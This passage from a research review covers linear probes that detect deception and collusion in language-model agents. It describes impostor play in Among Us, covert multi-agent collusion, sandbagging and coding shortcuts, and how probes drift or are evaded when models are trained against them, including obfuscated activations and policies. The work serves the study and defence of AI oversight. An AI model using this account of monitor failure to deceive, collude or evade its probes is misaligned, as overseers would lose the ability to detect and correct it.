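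A linear probe can't compute the site from the scout's role and planned symbol, because the site is the exclusive-or of the two. Jayabahu makes the same argument about his language models. If a linear probe decodes the site across a balanced mix of ally and rival episodes, the hidden state must contain more than the role and symbol. If only a non-linear probe succeeds, the experimenter should probe earlier steps, before the scout has chosen its symbol, and test whether changing the site encoded there changes the message.

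## Deception probes on language-model agents

Most work on detecting deception inside language models uses deception probes. These usually look for one direction that separates honest from deceptive text, and don't decode any private fact. Experiments with them are still relevant to comparing decoded facts with messages, because they show how well linear probes work on language-model agents and how easily a probe can learn something other than its label.

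### Probes trained on simple examples

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of deception and tested them in more realistic situations. They tried two training sets for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other used responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The model's behaviors in the test situations included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

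The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising but consider their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

Their caution makes sense if deception is rare. With a 1% false-positive rate, only about 9% of the probe's alarms would be genuine if one response in 1,000 were deceptive. That 1% rate also comes from chat unrelated to deception, so honest agents that discuss insider trading or play a bluffing game might set off the probe more often.

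### Impostors and crewmates

*Among Us* applies deception probes to language-model agents playing a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates move around a spaceship completing tasks, while two impostors pretend to do the same and try to kill crewmates unobserved. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or removing both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving for 50 steps. The prompts include the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

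Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every step for lying and deception. Lying meant saying something factually incorrect, and deception meant trying to mislead other players for an advantage, whether or not the statement was true. In one meeting, an impostor said that another player had gone to the Weapons room and then seemed to disappear. This statement would count as deception, even if accurate, if the impostor made it to divert suspicion.

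The researchers trained linear probes on Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, using the last ten tokens of each example at layer 20 of 40. They had four sources of training data:

- TruthfulQA, which pairs factual questions with correct and incorrect answers;
- DishonestQA, which has the same questions and answers plus an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest;
- RepEng, a set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples from earlier research;
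- logs of the game itself.

| Training data | AUROC for lying in the game | AUROC for deception in the game |
|---|---|---|
| RepEng | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Game logs | 0.863 | 1.000 |

Probes trained on the two question sets also performed well on the game, but probes trained on dishonesty did poorly on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest this is because a model reading a false answer in TruthfulQA isn't trying to be dishonest. To check, they gave the model the beginnings of false answers and let it continue. After "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will get", it wrote "tired and sore" rather than the false ending, "stuck that way". It didn't always correct itself. In another example, it kept the false claim that Henry VIII holds a turkey leg in his portrait.

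The probes also don't seem to identify a unique "deception direction". Probes trained on different small samples of the same data pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

The researchers tested individual features from a sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A feature described as promoting honesty reached an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception reached 0.851. Several others scored 0.5, and one for contexts involving deception scored 0.182. Steering with the best features didn't make impostors more honest. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate. The researchers tried these settings by hand and report examples rather than success rates. Casey and colleagues did reduce deception by steering a different model, so the failure may be specific to these features or this set-up.

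### Is the probe reading the role?

Each impostor's prompt identifies it as an impostor, and the deception labels in *Among Us* almost match that role. GPT-4o-mini was also given the player's role when it assigned the labels. For the autoencoder features, the label was the role itself, impostor or crewmate. A probe that detected only the role would therefore appear to detect deception, as with Jayabahu's rivals.

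The researchers varied how much of the text they included, which provides a partial test. These are the results for the RepEng probe:

| Text included | AUROC, all actions | AUROC, speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or statement alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus its observations | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Plus the system prompt, which states the role | 1.000 | 1.000 |

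The perfect scores in the last row are uninformative because the role is in the text. The agent's own notes can also reveal the role, as in a published transcript where they begin "I am an Impostor". The statement alone is a better test, and an AUROC of 0.984 there means that the probe can detect the role without a prompt that states it.

Without the prompt, the model processes the sentence out of context, and its activations no longer reflect the situation in which the agent chose to say it. The probe may therefore be measuring how suspicious the sentence sounds. The researchers noticed that their probes responded to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". Comparing the probes with a classifier trained only on the words of each statement would show how much the activations add.

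The AUROC of 0.941 for lying could also come from detecting a player's role rather than its lies. Suppose two impostors and five crewmates make 100 statements each, crewmates never lie, and impostors lie 70% of the time. Impostors then make 140 lies and 60 true statements, and crewmates make 500 true statements. A detector that gave every impostor statement the same score and every crewmate statement a lower one would rank each lie above all 500 crewmate statements and tie it with the 60 true impostor statements. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be (500 + 30) / 560 = 0.95, although it couldn't distinguish an impostor's lies from its true statements. The right test compares true and false statements from impostors only.

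Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found more direct evidence that a probe can detect an instruction instead of a lie. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these examples just as highly:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it answered correctly despite the instruction |
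|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar points out that such a probe might still be useful for detecting an intention to deceive. But these results don't show that the probe would detect an agent that begins to deceive because of its incentives, without an instruction to deceive in its prompt.

### Combining scores from several agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to detect whether some agents in a group are secretly working together. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has a "Core" set of 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss two options and vote. Each scenario has an honest version and one in which two agents have instructions to steer the vote while hiding their coordination.

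A linear probe trained on colluding and honest agents gives a direction d, and each agent j then gets the score

s_j = z_j · d

where z_j is the agent's activation vector. The researchers don't know in advance which agents are colluding, so they tested five ways of turning the four agents' data into one score for the group:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest of the four scores.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
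- Asymmetry Probe trains a second classifier on the variance, range and mean of the scores, along with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' full activation vectors in order of their scores, compresses the result to 50 numbers and trains a classifier on those.
- Activation Alignment ignores d and measures the average cosine similarity between the agents' activations.

Suppose two colluders score 2.0 and 1.6, and two honest agents score 0.3 and 0.1. The peak, which is the highest score, is 2.0. The split, which is the mean of the top two scores minus the mean of the other two, is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Now suppose four honest agents score 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 because an unfamiliar setting raises all their scores. Their peak of 2.1 looks more suspicious than the real collusion, but their split is only 0.2 because the split cancels any shift that affects everyone equally.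 However, the split is designed for exactly two colluders and would miss a group in which all four colluded.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the log-likelihood ratio between the best-fitting pair of colluders and no collusion is split² / (2σ²), so a large split is strong evidence of collusion. Peak Suspicion can be justified with a similar model in which only one agent's score is raised. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength.

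On Core, most methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 even on test scenarios from a domain left out of training. The researchers then applied the detectors without retraining to six new families of scenarios, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news coverage.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
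| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The GPT-OSS column covers only three families because the model produced no usable collusion in the others. In a separate blackjack task with covert coordination, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00, but it wasn't always the same method. For GPT-OSS, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on that task and Deception Split scored 0.40.

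Despite these averages, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the collusion in the six new families at a 1% false-positive rate, which limits its practical use. This figure is uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs. With so few, a 1% rate allows no false positives, so the cut-off depends on the single most suspicious honest run. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best AUROC on the new families was 0.635.

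Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that the agents hadn't been told to carry out. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug stopped them from sending enough information for a proper check. Agents sometimes approved work they couldn't verify, so the researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.728 and Activation Alignment 0.638, while the other three methods were at chance. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. A deception probe shouldn't detect that, so it isn't clear that the probes failed.

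The role problem affects NARCBench too, because colluders and honest agents have different system prompts. As a check, Rose and colleagues trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it scored near chance. This suggests that the real probe isn't detecting incidental differences between agents. But all the agents in the check have honest roles, so it can't show whether the real probe is detecting the instruction to collude. Activation Alignment has the same problem. Four agents with the same instructions may have more similar activations than two pairs with different instructions, even if no agent acts on them.

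### A much weaker result on a smaller model

A preliminary 2026 test used the Core scenarios on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found very little signal. It used 200 prompts, half with instructions to collude, and trained a separate probe on the final token at each of nine layers. AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.66 when training and test prompts could come from the same scenario. When whole scenarios were held out, it was between 0.55 and 0.60 at most layers and 0.625 at the best one.

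The average drop of 0.03 on held-out scenarios could easily be noise. Each scenario had four prompts, and AUROC varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.33. With 50 scenarios, the standard error is 0.33 / √50, or about 0.05, which is larger than the drop. The low scores need more explanation, since Rose and colleagues reached 1.00 on scenarios from the same set.

Model size may contribute to the weak result but can't explain it alone, because probes on small models can score perfectly on an easy task. In NARCBench, detection generally improved with size, although the four models differ in other ways. Kumar cites earlier work in which probes did little better than chance on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion. Yet Kumar's own probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the smallest Gemma model, which has 1 billion parameters.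 *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, even when the training and test questions covered different subjects, such as geography and science, but warns that the probe may have learned the template used to produce the lies.

The amount of data doesn't explain it either. Fifty collusion runs with four agents each give Rose and colleagues at most 200 activation vectors, about as many as the smaller test had. Combining the agents' scores doesn't help much. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and two of four agents collude, adding the four scores gives the same AUROC for the group as for a single agent.

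Differences in the task seem more important. Rose and colleagues averaged activations over three rounds of discussion and kept only runs in which the colluders had coordinated and voted as planned. The smaller test used a fixed final answer instead of letting the model write its own. Its label recorded only which instruction the model had received, so the model may not have behaved any differently in some of the "colluding" examples.

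In the smaller test, a classifier trained on the words of the prompts could clearly separate the two conditions, mainly because the instructions to collude named the option to push for. But little of this information was linearly readable at the final token. This suggests that the choice of token position and the fixed answer limited the result at least as much as the model's ability to represent collusion did. Running the smaller model through the full NARCBench procedure would show what difference size makes.

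### Changes of style and domain

A deception probe should work whatever style the agent writes in. Kumar tested this with probes trained on ordinary answers to the factual questions. The Gemma models were then told to answer in eight styles, including pirate, poetic, sarcastic and formal academic.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary answers | AUROC, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
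| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar suggests that the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. The larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes these differences.

Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data gave an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came entirely from narrow training data, but the results don't quite support this. For the new experiment, Kumar switched the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on ordinary answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. Most of the improvement from 0.485 therefore came before any examples in other styles were added. The 4B model's scores without the added examples also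 differ between the two experiments, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

Changing the type of deception caused problems that changing layers didn't solve. Kumar compared false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and cases from a benchmark called MASK in which the model's statement contradicts a separate estimate of what it believes. The AUROCs for the 27B model were:

| Training data | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
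|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

The contradicted beliefs come closest to a mismatch between knowledge and message, since their label depends on both the statement and the belief. A probe trained on false answers ranked them almost backwards, so a monitor using it would usually score deceptive statements as more honest than honest ones. The probe in *Rift* transferred perfectly between subjects, but the template stayed the same, whereas Kumar changed the kind of deception.

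Kumar also argues that deception isn't a single direction, because the first principal component of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weak because the first principal component is the direction in which activations vary most, which need not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it was nearly perfect on each dataset. The failed transfers are better evidence that no one direction works for every kind of deception.

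A model's uncertainty about its next word, which lying might increase, does not explain the probe's performance. Removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### What labels for private facts would add

A private-information probe can avoid role-reading because its label can vary while the role stays the same. An impostor may be in any of 14 rooms when it kills someone. Suppose it kills someone in Electrical and tells the meeting it was in Navigation, but a probe decodes "Electrical". The player's role alone wouldn't be enough to produce that answer. The experimenter would also know which fact the message misrepresented, and could check whether the other players believed the false claim.

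The probe would miss deception about anything else, such as a true remark about another player's movements that diverts suspicion. A deception probe might still give that remark a high score.

Labelling facts in a game is cheap. *Among Us* spent about $100 on 400 games, $2 on having GPT-4o-mini label them, and $400 on computing for the probes. The game already records where everyone is and who killed whom, so a short program could label those facts. A language model could extract players' claims about them, probably at a similar price to GPT-4o-mini's labels, though someone would need to check a sample.

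A probe needs more labeled examples when the fact it decodes has more possible values. At 100 examples per value, a deception probe needs 200, while a probe for the agent's room needs 1,400. A probe for the killer's identity would need another set of labels. The room is also a poor first choice because the prompt lists the agent's recent moves, so the probe might only detect a copy of that information. Decoding something the agent has to work out, such as which player could have witnessed the kill, would be more informative, and the game log can supply those labels too.

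Labels are harder to produce outside a game. To decode whether a trading agent acted on an insider tip, researchers would have to write many versions of the scenario, with and without the tip, and make sure that nothing else revealed the label. They would also have to decide in advance that the tip was the fact worth decoding. A deception probe doesn't require that decision, so it could help select suspicious messages for closer examination if it works on the kind of deception in question.

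## What further training does to a probe

Researchers fitted most of the probes above to networks that had finished training. If training continues, the weights change, and a probe that keeps its old direction and cut-off can start misclassifying.

Suppose a probe scores the scout's hidden state +2 when the resource is at A and −2 when it is at B, and the experimenter decodes a positive score as A and a negative score as B. Further training lowers every score by 3, so A episodes now score −1 and B episodes −5. The AUROC is still 1 because the ranking hasn't changed, but the experimenter now decodes B every time. When an honest scout correctly signals A, the experimenter sees a mismatch. When a rival scout sees A and sends the receiver to B, the decoded site matches the receiver's interpretation of the signal, so the deception looks like an honest error.

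### Weights, partners and situations

An old probe can fail because the scout's network represents the site differently, because the scout's own behaviour takes it into new situations, or because its partner has changed. Separating these causes requires saved copies of both agents from before and after the extra training, and recordings of whole episodes.

The basic test is to replay the same observations through different weights. A recurrent network's hidden state depends on everything it has seen, so each replay has to start at the first step of the episode. The experimenter then applies the old probe, unchanged, to these combinations:

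| Scout network | Who played the recorded episodes | What a fall in accuracy points to |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old scout, old receiver | Nothing (this is the baseline) |
| New | Old scout, old receiver | A changed representation |
| Old | New scout, old receiver | New situations that the scout's behaviour creates |
| Old | New scout, new receiver | Those situations, plus any that the receiver creates |

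After further training, the scout might wait longer before signalling, so the experimenter would be applying the old probe to hidden states from longer after the scout saw the site. Changes in the network and in the episodes can interact, so the experimenter should test the new network on the new episodes too. The experimenter can also remove the partner's influence by freezing the receiver while the scout continues training.

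Further training can also change how the receiver interprets messages, as it did for the team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment. This can create a mismatch between what the probe finds and what the message signals, even if the probe works perfectly, so the experimenter has to measure the receiver's interpretation again at every checkpoint.

If the changed representation is responsible, the next step is to fit a new probe to the further-trained network. If the new probe succeeds, the network still encodes the information, but in a different way. If it fails, the network may no longer encode the site, as Lambrechts and colleagues' agents gradually lost irrelevant facts, or it may encode the site in a form that a linear probe can't read.

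### Information that moves and information that disappears

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that further training can either change how a model encodes the information a probe reads or remove that information. When a language model continued ordinary training, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases and needed no labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Under a different training objective, which pushed activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves, newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information had gone.

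How much performance a probe loses depends on the kind of update and on what the probe decodes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two language models and tested them on the same prompts after various updates to the models. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, did so in 1.9%. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for probes for private personal data and in 8% for probes for refusal. Duan refitted the probe in 42 cases, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

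A probe's cut-off can stop working even when its AUROC is stable, as in the scout example. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a cut-off so that a probe for harmful requests would flag about 1% of harmless ones. After one model update, the probe flagged 15.12% of them, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main tests. A mismatch experiment uses the cut-off to get a definite answer, A or B, so the experimenter should check it separately from AUROC.

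None of those updates isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary run on models trained from their base versions by reinforcement learning alone. The models' activations had barely changed, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The paper draws no general conclusion from this because the models changed too little to test whether probes survive change. Shire and Kim also cite a study that tracked probes through supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages and found most of the loss in probe performance after the supervised stage.

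### Drift in a coding task with a shortcut

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning on a task where drift did affect a deception probe. The model had to write a function and earned reward for passing one visible test. It could solve the problem properly or write code that just returned the expected answer. Hidden tests showed which it had done.

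The researchers trained the probe on chat examples in which the model stated a true or false fact. After each statement, they added a question asking whether the model had answered truthfully, filled in the answer "Yes", and recorded the activations at that word. The "Yes" was a lie only when the statement was false. The probe had a high AUC on the coding task before reinforcement learning.

Some runs rewarded only the test result, while others also subtracted a penalty based on the probe's score. Another penalty, the KL term, grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from the original model's. After training, Taufeeque and colleagues applied the probe to the final model and had the original model process the same output.

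| What the final model does | Probe on final model | Probe on original model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | No alarm | No alarm | Honest |
| Takes the shortcut | Alarm | Alarm | Blatant deception |
| Takes the shortcut | No alarm | Alarm | Obfuscated activations |
| Takes the shortcut | No alarm | No alarm | Obfuscated policy |

This repeats the replay test, holding the text constant and changing the weights. In the third row, the output still triggers the original model's probe, so the lack of a detection on the final model must come from changed activations. In the fourth row, the output itself no longer triggers the original model's probe.

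Obfuscated activations appeared with or without the probe penalty, so a model can stop triggering a detector that had no influence on its training. "Obfuscated" is misleading here if it suggests that the model was hiding something. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the drift as a change of belief. Perhaps the trained model no longer represents the shortcut as dishonest, in which case the probe might still work on ordinary lies. Or it may still represent the shortcut as dishonest, but along a different direction. Refitting the probe on the original chat examples and testing it on the shortcut would help to distinguish these possibilities.

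Obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers added the probe penalty. But when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough, training produced honest policies, and it did so reliably at a KL coefficient of 0.1. These models performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to take the shortcut. That value is specific to this set-up, and a strong KL penalty helps only if the original model is worth staying close to.

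### What a policy gradient can and can't change

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe penalty in policy-gradient training gives the model an incentive to change its outputs, but none to disguise its activations. The mathematics is short. Let r(y) be the task reward for output y, s_θ(y) the probe's score when a model with weights θ produces it, and λ the strength of the penalty. Leaving out the KL term, the expected reward is

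J = Σ_y π_θ(y) [r(y) − λ s_θ(y)]

and its full gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[(r − λ s_θ) ∇ log π_θ(y)] − λ E[∇ s_θ(y)]

When the reward includes a penalty for a high probe score, its gradient has two parts. The first makes outputs with a high reward and a low probe score more likely. The second would alter the activations so that the same output got a lower score. A standard policy-gradient algorithm treats the reward as a plain number and computes only the first part. Activations can still change, because every update alters shared weights, but the penalty doesn't push them in the direction that would fool the probe.

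*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the other kind of training, in which the gradient passes through the probe, using fine-tuning with no task reward. Training models against a frozen probe for harmful answers reduced the probe's loss to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had shifted across the probe's fixed boundary, and a newly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers.

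Refitting the probe after every update gave much better results. On 100 prompts from MASK, the benchmark Kumar used to test whether models contradict their own beliefs, a Qwen3-14B model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. Its general abilities did not decline. During the harmfulness runs, the refitted probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° over 50 updates.

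### A probe used as the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a small Stanford student project from June 2026, compares reading a probe with rewarding its output. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, and used a program to check the answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.982. A probe fitted before that training still scored 0.953 afterward, so drift was mild here.

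Without further training, choosing the attempt that the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checking program's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%.

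The probe had learned stylistic features that usually accompanied correct answers, and the policy learned to produce those features without answering correctly. When the students multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, wrong answers could get only a very low score and the collapse did not occur, but accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy before this training but began to affect it afterward. At one of three strengths, the effect differed from that of a random direction by 8.3 percentage points. With about 100 starting points, the standard error of that difference is roughly 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The collapse is far too large to be chance on the test problems, but the students ran the experiment only at this model size and from two starting points.

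### Observation and training

When a probe is used only for observation, tests measure its errors on outputs that the probe did not influence. Once the probe affects reward, training favours outputs that the probe gets wrong. The earlier accuracy figure then no longer applies, even if the probe and the representation haven't changed.

Suppose a probe decodes the site correctly in 95% of the scout game's layouts and always fails in the rest. A rival that sends 1,000 false messages, spread evenly over the layouts, produces 950 detectable mismatches. If the experimenter then penalises each mismatch, the rival might stop sending false messages where the probe works and continue where it fails. The penalty would have removed 95% of the false messages, but the probe would detect none of the remaining 50.

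This example illustrates both sides of a current dispute over training on probes. Supporters argue that rewards based on outputs encourage a model to look honest, and that a probe may provide information the output doesn't. The honest policies in *The Obfuscation Atlas* and the higher MASK scores show that such training can change behaviour as intended. An imperfect penalty can still help if honesty is an easier way to earn reward than evading the probe.

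One objection to training against probes is that auditors need a detector that training has not touched. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. But *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that fresh probes still detected dishonesty after its training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used in training. On MASK, they scored only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training. The honesty runs lasted just 30 updates, and longer training against constantly refitted probes might make dishonesty harder for any probe to detect.

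*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a lie detector only when labelling the preference data, with no penalty during reinforcement learning. This reduces the model's opportunities to exploit the detector, though the model can still learn the detector's errors from the labels.

The case for a probe penalty is weak in the scout game because the simulator records the site. An experimenter who wants honest scouts can penalise false messages directly and keep the probe for measurement. The choice is harder in a deployed system, which has no such record.

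### From language models to small agents

The language models in these studies had already learned a lot before the tests began, whereas a GRU scout starts with random weights and builds its representation of the site during reinforcement learning. I therefore expect the scout's early and late checkpoints to differ more than a language model's. The scout also has no honest original model for a KL penalty to preserve, although a copy trained only on cooperative episodes could serve as one.

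The policy-gradient argument applies to small networks too, but an agent's actions affect what it sees later. If the experimenter penalised mismatches between the decoded site and the message, a scout could avoid the penalty by never looking at the site. A policy gradient can reinforce that behaviour, which would leave the probe with nothing to decode. The argument is also less reassuring for architectures like Blumenkamp and Prorok's, where one vector is both hidden state and message, so changing the message also changes the activations.

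Refitting is easier in a game than in the coding task because the simulator supplies the labels. But none of the training studies in this section has a second learning agent, so they provide no evidence on how changing partners affect a probe. For a scout and receiver that learn together, the missing measurements are:

- the accuracy of old and freshly fitted probes on the same replayed episodes, at regular intervals during training;
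- the same accuracies when the receiver stays frozen, compared with runs in which it keeps learning;
- the receiver's reading of each symbol at every checkpoint;
- the number of false messages, according to the simulator, in matched runs with and without a penalty for decoded mismatches.
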